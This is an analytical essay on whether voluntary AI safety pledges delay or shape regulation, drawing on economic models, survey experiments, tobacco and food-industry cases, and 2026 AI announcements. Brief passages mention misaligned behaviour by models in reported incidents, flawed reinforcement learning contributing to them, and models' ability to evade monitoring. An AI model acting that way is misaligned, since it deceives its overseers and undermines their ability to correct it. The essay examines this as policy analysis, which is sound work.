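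One study tested whether a greater threat of regulation produces more voluntary action, using data on 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 without a law requiring it. Releases per dollar of goods were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, after adjusting for income, population and other factors. Membership is only an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, because conservationists can also influence a company as its customers, neighbours or employees.

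### Promises that nobody can check

Maxwell and colleagues assumed that voluntary pollution cuts are binding and visible to consumers. They had in mind steps such as building cleaner equipment into a factory, which, unlike most AI safety pledges, a company can't quietly reverse.

Suppose the companies promise something worth 70, and the group believes them and doesn't lobby. If the companies then deliver only 20, the group is 50 worse off than if it had lobbied, and the companies have avoided the law by delivering less than a third of what they promised.

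A careful group would allow for this possibility. If it thought it was equally likely to get 70 or 20, it would value the promise at 45 and would do better to lobby. This suspicion would hurt an honest company. To make its offer worth 70 at those odds, the company would have to promise 120, which is more than the law would have required. It would save a great deal by letting an inspector confirm that it was delivering 70.

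An empty promise can therefore pre-empt a law only if the people who would have lobbied overestimate what the companies will do, as safety-washing leads them to. If they later find out and start lobbying, the companies have still gained time. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled the contest over time and concluded that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A delay of a few years matters more for AI than for most industries, because the technology changes so much in that time.

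### What the experiments found

The model assumes that voluntary action makes people less interested in a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this on American voters, environmental activists and government officials.

They asked each person about several of six environmental issues, which included overfishing of bluefin tuna and plastic food packaging. People first said whether the government should impose a strict rule, usually a ban. They then read about companies voluntarily taking a milder step and answered again. On packaging, for example, the government would ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, while the companies would make their containers from at least 30% recycled material, or 70% in a more demanding version. Sometimes every company in the industry took part and sometimes only half.

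Malhotra and colleagues measured support for the strict rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, support fell by about 20 points when every company took the demanding step and by 13 to 16 points when every company took the easier one. It fell by at most 3 points when half the companies took part. People who had signed a climate petition reacted similarly.

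Officials also became less supportive of regulation, though by less than the activists. In a second survey, of 608 officials, the share who favoured regulation fell by 11 percentage points when all companies took part, 6 points when 95% did, and 3 points when 75% did. A few companies that stay out can therefore greatly reduce the political benefit for the rest. Members of the general public also became less supportive, but they did not distinguish between demanding and easy steps, so an industry that cared only about public opinion would have little reason to choose demanding ones.

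However, corporate action can also raise support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) examined support for laws that would make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory. It found that company announcements could increase support, depending on people's politics. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports that this effect was stronger among conservatives, and presents two further experiments designed to find out why the earlier results conflicted.

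Kim and colleagues recruited over 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the American population, and used real corporate pledges. In their first experiment, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste and measured support for laws that add a refundable deposit to the price of a bottle. The promises had no statistically significant effect on support. They made the company look more moral and more credible, but did not make people more likely to follow its advice for or against the laws.

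The second experiment concerned neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Voluntary action had a better chance of changing minds on this subject, because few people have firm opinions about it and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, which the environmental group Friends of the Earth praised. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test, in which the whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

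| Who acted | Proposed law | Who answered | Change in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company in the industry | Usually a ban | Audubon affiliates | Down 13 to 21 |
| Every company in the industry | Usually a ban | Government officials, first survey | Down 7 to 12 |
| Half of the companies | Usually a ban | Both groups | Between down 3 and up 1 |
| Coca-Cola | Bottle deposits | US public | No significant change |
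| Walmart | Limits on neonicotinoids | US public | Up about 3 |
| Every company in the industry (repeat test) | Ban on neonicotinoids | US public | No change overall; down less than 2 among those who passed the check |

The studies disagree partly because they asked people about different laws. Someone who wants to ban plastic packaging may sensibly settle for recycled packaging if the whole industry adopts it. That person might still support a law requiring recycled packaging, but Malhotra and colleagues did not ask about one. When the law would only require what a company already does, as in Dana and Nadler's experiments, the company's action works more like an endorsement of the law.

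It also matters whether one company or a whole industry acts, because one company's good conduct doesn't stop the others from carrying on as before. Kim and colleagues found signs that two beliefs affected support for the rules in opposite ways. People who had read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support for them. But they also thought someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

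These differences can't explain why the repeat test found so little, since it concerned the same insecticides and participation by the whole industry. Malhotra and colleagues had used about 4,000 more participants to check whether their result came from asking people the same question twice, and concluded that it did not. People may have become more used to corporate pledges in the intervening years, but nobody has shown this.

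For the general public, the newer and more realistic experiments deserve more weight, and they suggest the effect is small. The evidence on officials is more worrying but less certain. Kim and colleagues did not test officials, and only 923 of the 10,200 whom Malhotra and colleagues first contacted completed the survey. About three quarters of the 923 worked in local government, which does not regulate frontier AI. Malhotra and colleagues also told participants to suppose that the companies were really taking the steps. Reduced support for a ban may be a reasonable response to real steps, so the result doesn't show that an empty promise would have persuaded anyone.

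### What people want from AI rules

None of these experiments concerned AI. The largest recent experiment on AI, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), measured what people prefer, not how they react to a pledge. It surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries.

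Each participant also compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

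People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for governments over companies was about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. On AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference either.

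This pattern could help an industry pre-empt a law. If people care much more about whether rules protect them than about who writes them, a company-run scheme that promises safety may be more popular than a government plan that promises innovation. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that companies had already signed a pledge or that they might not follow their own rules. They also ran the survey before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have changed people's opinions about who should write the rules.

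### The tobacco industry's research committee

Experiments measure opinions within minutes, but an industry may try to delay a law for decades. The American tobacco industry is the best-documented example because a court later obtained its internal papers.

In December 1953 the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Researchers had just reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused cancer when painted on the skin of mice. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said they regarded people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and believed their products were not harmful. They promised to pay for research through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They also promised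 that a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run it and that a board of scientists with no stake in the industry would advise it.

The tobacco companies' 1954 pledge appeared more substantial than what most AI companies have promised jointly. It had named companies, funding and outside scientists. The industry's research committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, went on to spend roughly $300 million, and some of the research was good.

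In August 2006 a federal judge in Washington, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for half a century to deceive the public. She found that the committee had served largely as a public relations tool. It mostly avoided testing directly whether smoking caused disease, and company lawyers picked some of the projects. The companies kept telling the public that the question was open, although their own scientists and executives knew of the danger. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

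The ruling established fraud, but not that the committee delayed regulation. The timing suggests it may have. Cigarette consumption per adult dipped in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a record in 1963. Congress did not require health warnings on packets until 1965, and federal regulators got broad authority over tobacco products only in 2009. However, many voters smoked, and politicians from tobacco-growing states had a lot of influence in Congress, so strict laws might have come slowly even without the committee.

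The industry's papers provide better evidence of its intentions. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying group, described the industry's strategy over the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wrote that this strategy had served the industry in the courts, in politics and in public opinion, and listed support for scientific research as part of it.

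The tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say that theirs might be catastrophic. But in both industries, paying for studies of a danger is useful and can also support the argument that it's too early to act. In 1954, an outsider would have learned more from who would choose the projects and whether any of the money would pay for direct tests of cigarettes than from the size of the budget.

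### England's Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal for England in March 2011. Food and drink companies, retailers and other organisations chose from lists of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, and published reports on their progress. Ministers presented it as a faster alternative to legislation, though they said they would consider stronger measures if it failed. The British Medical Association and several other health organisations refused to sign up to the alcohol part, complaining that it had no clear targets and no penalties.

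Cécile Knai and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used companies' published plans and progress reports to assess how much the deal's alcohol pledges added to what the companies were already doing. About 65% of the signatories had pledged to do things they already seemed committed to. Around 14% of the progress reports for 2014 were identical to those for 2013. Some producers and retailers reported cutting the amount of alcohol they sold, mainly by launching weaker drinks rather than weakening existing ones. The researchers reached a similar conclusion about the food pledges, many of which covered work that was probably under way before the deal.

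The researchers relied on what companies wrote, so they may have missed changes that nobody reported. But trends in salt intake also count against the deal. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency ran a voluntary programme to reduce salt in food, with specific targets and public monitoring. Anthony Laverty and colleagues calculated in 2019 that men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year under that programme but by only 0.11 grams a year after the deal replaced it. Women's intake followed the same pattern. The food industry may have made the easiest cuts first, which would explain part of the slowdown.

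The comparison between the two salt programmes suggests that companies do more when an agency sets targets, measures the results and might push for a law. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, companies offered less once the threat of regulation had weakened. Both programmes were voluntary, so the comparison is not evidence against voluntary action in general.

It is harder to say whether the deal prevented any laws. In 2012 the government planned a minimum price for alcohol in England, and in 2013 it shelved the plan. Yet in 2016 it announced a tax on sugary drinks, which the deal's signatories also sold. The government had been reluctant to regulate from the start, and the deal may have been a result of that reluctance rather than its cause. It might have passed no more laws without the deal.

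### Pledges and laws on AI

The American record on AI pledges is short and mixed. The White House announced the first voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The pledges did not prevent regulation, but they may not have caused it either, because the White House said when it announced them that it was already preparing an order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

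After the accord of September 2026, members of Congress continued to propose laws on frontier AI, but none had passed by early December. This is weak evidence that the accord pre-empted them, because nine or ten weeks is a very short time to pass a law, and Congress had not passed one on frontier AI in the previous three years. The administration had also made clear that it did not want strict rules. As with the Responsibility Deal, a government that is reluctant to legislate may both make a voluntary agreement and pass no law.

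Australia took the opposite course. On 10 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan for binding rules. Frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Piper Alderman adds that they would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change.

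Australia had begun moving toward mandatory regulation before the accord, so disappointment with the accord did not prompt the move. On 16 July, the law firm Gadens was already advising developers to prepare for a mandatory national framework (*Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, 2026). The break-in at the government's health website happened in June, though OpenAI told the government only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the new rules as the government's response to that break-in.

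The incident also explains some of the content. The government commissioned a review of the break-in in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including that it consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by their models and consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. A parliamentary committee had sent its own early advice on 12 October, and each of the six announced duties reflects something in that letter. The accord probably had little to do with any of this and did not prevent it, which is not surprising, since the companies made their promises to the American president.

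Even a much longer list of pledges and laws would be hard to interpret. According to Maxwell and colleagues, companies act voluntarily when they fear regulation, so pledges should be most common when laws are most likely. If some of those laws pass, the pledges will appear to have encouraged them, even though there might have been more or stricter laws without the pledges. Researchers would need to compare places with similar pressure for regulation but different pledges. Without such a comparison, the best evidence is what companies and legislators say when a particular bill is under discussion.

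Some evidence comes from California's debate over the bill that became SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that the state treat a company as complying with its rules if the company had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's reason was to spare developers from conflicting requirements, which is a fair concern, but the proposal would have let a voluntary agreement replace a duty under state law. California did not adopt it in that form.

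### Delay, or a first draft of the law

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety techniques themselves can serve to hold off regulation. They borrow a distinction between avoiding a law and changing it from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs designed to get around copyright law. They apply the idea of avoidance to privacy techniques that may take a company's data outside existing rules, and the idea of change to the tests companies use to measure dangerous abilities in their models.

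Yew and Judge argue that AI companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes voluntary frameworks seem adequate. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies describe the same science as too young to write into law. In their account, the companies then fund more research, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume. They cite OpenAI, which called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei, who wrote about a California bill in 2024 that the field's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

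Yew and Judge describe a way in which pre-emption could work, but they don't measure how often it does or show that these arguments changed any legislator's mind. They also don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The two statements about the science are compatible, since a test may be good enough to make a company more cautious but too unreliable to justify a fine. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

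Still, companies can appeal to immature science to justify delay indefinitely, as tobacco companies did. A company that wants legislators to wait should be able to say what result would make the science mature enough and when it expects that result.

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that companies can try out a practice, find out what it costs, and show that it is possible. Legislators can then make it compulsory for companies that refused to adopt it. The two experiments in which support for regulation rose fit this account, since people seemed to treat a company's participation as a sign that the rules were workable.

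Responsible Care, an older example from the chemical industry, did not make its members cleaner, but its codes covered many of the same subjects as the November 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Under the amendments, federal agencies had to require chemical plants to analyse their hazards, train their workers, and plan for accidents. The industry's process safety code, adopted the same year, called for much the same from members. The overlap doesn't prove that the code shaped the law. Both followed Bhopal, and the companies could see the legislation coming, so they may have written the code to match what they expected Congress to do. Even if they did, the code gave members an early start on duties the law was about to impose on everyone.

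The same thing seems to be happening with AI. SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Australia's planned duties to publish frameworks and allow independent evaluation resemble the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Without the companies' promises, legislators might have had to invent these requirements themselves.

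A law based on a voluntary code can also keep the code's gaps, such as letting companies set their own thresholds, as SB 53 does. The Australian plan goes beyond the accord by requiring companies to report incidents, which governments have more reason to want than companies do.

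## How to tell a symbolic initiative from a structural one

Few joint announcements become law, and readers have to judge most of them on the day they appear, from a press release and perhaps a page of text. An initiative is structural if it changes how participants behave by changing who can see information, make decisions, stop activities or impose penalties. It is symbolic if it changes only what participants say or display.

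### Nine questions to ask

An outsider can usually answer these questions from public documents. Much of the evidence behind the questions comes from other industries, and it is stronger for some questions than for others.

- Is the commitment specific enough that a company could break it? If not, nobody can ever show that the company failed. The evidence is mixed. Salt intake in England fell faster under a programme with numerical targets than under the looser Responsibility Deal, but the earlier programme may have had the easier cuts to make.
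- Does it require anything new? A company that promises what it already does can keep its word without changing. There is strong evidence that this happens, most clearly in the Responsibility Deal's alcohol pledges.
- Is there a date? Without one, a company can put the work off indefinitely and never be in breach. The evidence is mixed. The number of AI companies with a published safety framework rose from three before the Seoul pledge to twelve just after its deadline, and was still twelve nine months later, but European law was approaching too.
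- Who outside the company can see how it performs? Outsiders can't respond to a failure they never learn about. The evidence is mixed, because campaigners could check the Alliance's repair figures in Bangladesh only against inspections that the Accord had published, while INPO has influenced nuclear plants for decades with confidential ratings.
- Who chooses that outsider? A checker who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to please it. The evidence is strong. In the Gujarat experiment, false reports fell sharply once factories no longer chose and paid their auditors, though the new rules also raised fees and added rechecks.
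- What follows a breach? A promise that costs nothing to break is likely to give way when keeping it becomes expensive. The evidence is mixed. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little effect until a regulator closed the plant, but the Alliance, which no union could take to arbitration, reported about as many repairs as the Accord.
- Can a member leave at no cost? If so, no penalty can exceed what membership is worth. The evidence is mixed, because banks did abandon the Net-Zero Banking Alliance when politics turned against it, but they also faced legal risks if they stayed.
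- Can the body act against a founder? It usually depends most on the companies that set it up and pay for it. This is only plausible, since few industry bodies have publicly tried.
- Who is absent from the table? People who would bear the harm can't object to terms they had no part in writing. This is also only plausible. Unions helped to run the Accord and not the Alliance, and the two repaired a similar share of hazards.

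The table applies the questions to seven of the initiatives described earlier. A "yes" always points towards a structural initiative.

| Sign | White House accord, 2026 | Seoul pledge | METR at Anthropic | Responsible Care, 1990s | Responsibility Deal | INPO | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Requires something new | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
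| Has a date | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders see performance | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Company doesn't choose the checker | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breach has consequences | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving is costly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can act against a founder | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
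| Those at risk have a seat | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The marks are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with some. METR's access to Anthropic is especially hard to mark because METR published an inconvenient finding, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality".

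One "no" can outweigh several "yes" answers, so counting the yeses would be a mistake. The Seoul pledge set a deadline and required something new of most signatories, but some missed the deadline without consequence. INPO publishes little and gives the public no seat, yet utilities can't ignore it because an insurer and a regulator back it.

The signs can also be misleading. Responsible Care does badly on almost every row, but its members probably had fewer accidents. FINRA would do well on nearly all of them, but its inspectors still missed Madoff's fraud. INPO and the Bangladesh Accord both have a "yes" for choosing the checker, consequences, exit and founders, so we can't tell from these cases which of the four matters most.

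### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* quotes their statement that they are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

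Withholding the details of an attack limits what outsiders can see, but they don't need those details to judge whether the companies keep their promises, and publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic's conduct earlier that week also supports an innocent explanation. It published four theoretical papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards, which companies are adopting because they should withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of those standards, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). A company that withheld findings merely because they were awkward would probably have withheld that finding.

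In the strongest part of the joint statement, both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems to the new standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Two days before, they and six other companies had issued a statement that supported the government's guidance and urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, but gave no date for the signatories' own systems. After June 2027, critics will be able to tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI are late. Anyone can test which encryption methods a public web server accepts, though only the companies and people they allow in can inspect the internal systems.

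The rest is harder to check. The companies said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but set no standard for those safeguards to meet. Neither company promised to stop looking for weaknesses. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The earlier migration date also protects the companies themselves, so they might have chosen it without a joint statement. The National Security Agency had already called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The date shows that the companies take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether they would put other people's safety ahead of their own interests.

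### The six-week delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

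The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so a training run that starts in January can use whatever the staff have learned since November. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would offset some of the delay, though by no means all (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

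A less prominent promise may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the same rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the one-time training delay because it recurs with every new model.

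The training delay was not symbolic, because Anthropic changed what its staff worked on. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Since the delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, the number of days gained is a poor measure of whether Anthropic kept its word. It is more useful for checking whether the announcement misled any readers who took a six-week delay to mean that dangerous AI would arrive six weeks later.

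*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to start training. Both points are fair, but the post also gives some of the best evidence that the delay was real. It reports that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. A false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also means the decision was at least five weeks old when it made headlines.

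Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a costly sacrifice, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. METR could provide better evidence. If its staff inside Anthropic confirmed the original date, the standard for restarting, and whether Anthropic met it, outsiders would no longer have to take the company's word for the delay.

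### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. He suggested measuring this partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each step, a model gives a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over a test text of N pieces, and perplexity follows from it:

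loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and about 0.76 for a recent model that made important discoveries in mathematics (a perplexity of about 2.1). He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

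PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, so no company can yet break the promise. OpenAI could have set a limit for itself, for example by committing not to train a model below 0.70 until it had a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's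 version of an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no drawback, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. They might also do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

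Kaplan works for a competitor, and the ability scores come from Anthropic's own index. But Pachocki had already listed the omission of later training as a weakness of the measure, and the point about gaming shows a limitation of the first question on the list. A number makes a promise specific, but a company that controls the measurement can meet the number without restraining itself. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An independent evaluator with a private test text could make the figures more comparable, but would still need Kaplan's additional measures, including a model's ability after all training and its ability to evade monitoring.

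The proposed limit is only an idea, but the exchange has already given outsiders more information. OpenAI published figures that gave its rivals a clearer view of its progress, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve, which AI companies rarely do.

### When empty words come to bind

The day of an announcement may be too early to judge an initiative by these questions. An empty promise can gain substance later, partly because the company made it in public.

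Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility that a gap between talk and action is not always hypocrisy. They used the term "aspirational talk" for statements of ideals that a company does not yet meet. Announcing an ideal can change a company, because it gives managers something to aim at and critics words to quote back. If the public insists that companies claim only what they already do, companies may choose lower ideals. The argument doesn't show how often such talk leads to change.

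Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar case for AI safety frameworks in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Karnofsky argues that waiting for mature research could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments, try them and improve them, as they do with products. He suggests that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so readers have reason to test the argument, though these ties don't make it wrong.

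Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their frameworks often, so they would do well by Karnofsky's measure, the frequency of revisions. But both weakened their promises to pause. Critics should therefore also ask whether a revision makes a commitment easier or harder to break.

The best-known evidence that public promises can constrain the companies that make them comes from bank lending. In June 2003 ten banks, including Citigroup and Barclays, adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for financing large projects such as dams and pipelines. They agreed to assess projects against the environmental and social standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Nobody outside the banks enforced the rules, and campaigners suspected they were a public relations exercise.

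Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert argued in a 2012 article on the Equator Principles that banks can adopt a responsible-lending standard largely for show and then become committed to it. Once a bank has publicly called itself a responsible lender, critics can compare its loans with that claim, and abandoning the claim becomes embarrassing. The researchers called this moral entrapment, and the gradual result "creeping commitment".

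The rules did become stricter. In 2006 the banks lowered the minimum project size from $50 million to $10 million and required members to report publicly every year. In 2013 they extended the rules to some corporate loans. They tightened the rules again in 2019, after protests against members that had financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States.

Stricter rules do not prove that the projects got better, because the banks still apply the rules to their own loans. The banks could also withdraw from the commitment. In March 2024 Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo left the association that runs the principles. Citigroup was a founder and left after more than twenty years of membership.

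The Equator Principles had two advantages that the AI companies' frameworks lack. The banks tied their promise to standards written by the International Finance Corporation, and they updated the principles when it revised those standards in 2006 and 2012. An AI company writes its own thresholds and can loosen them when a model gets close to them. In the one clear case in which OpenAI restored a dropped subject, manipulation returned to its framework after the European code had named it, which fits this explanation.

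Campaigners could also see when a bank fell short, because a pipeline has a route, a list of lenders and people living beside it, and campaign groups followed the banks for years. Training runs and internal tests happen inside the company, so a critic may never learn that an AI company fell short. The tobacco companies' research promise could stay hollow for decades partly because the public couldn't see that lawyers were choosing the research projects.

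These comparisons make it plausible that a pledge is more binding when outsiders can see whether the company has broken it and the company can't rewrite it alone. The evidence is thin, though. Researchers are more likely to study a standard that lasted than one its members forgot, so published cases probably make pledges look more binding than they usually are.

### The cost of too much suspicion

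False accusations also do harm. A company that expects to be accused of safety-washing whatever it says may say less, as Nike did after the Kasky case. In Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's 2011 model of environmental claims, an activist can punish a company for publishing good news about its performance while hiding the bad. The threat leads some companies to disclose everything and others to disclose nothing.

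Some companies do seem to keep quiet about their climate targets. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. The survey relies on what companies say, and South Pole sells climate services, so the pattern matters more than the exact share. Some of the silence may be healthy, if the claims the companies would have made were misleading.

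Companies that make specific statements attract the most suspicion. Critics can compare "six weeks" with a forecast of two to three days, but they can't check "appropriate safeguards" against anything. If companies that name a figure are criticized more than those that stay vague, the next announcement will be vaguer. A delay also costs money, and if everyone dismisses it as publicity, a company that really delays gains no more trust than one that only talks about it.

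Critics can avoid punishing disclosure by crediting the parts of an announcement that pass and naming the parts that fail. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, usually a severe critic of the companies, thanked it and added, "More than Anthropic did!" *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) includes his comment alongside doubts about the measure. Anthropic published its own curve soon afterwards. Kaplan presented it as a response to Pachocki, and there is no evidence that Kokotajlo's comparison played a part, but this kind of pressure rewards disclosure.

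Critics should also be willing to say what evidence would prove them wrong. A critic who doubts Anthropic's delay could say before January that public confirmation from METR would be enough, and withdraw the charge if METR gave it. If Anthropic then refused to let METR check, the critic would have a much stronger case.
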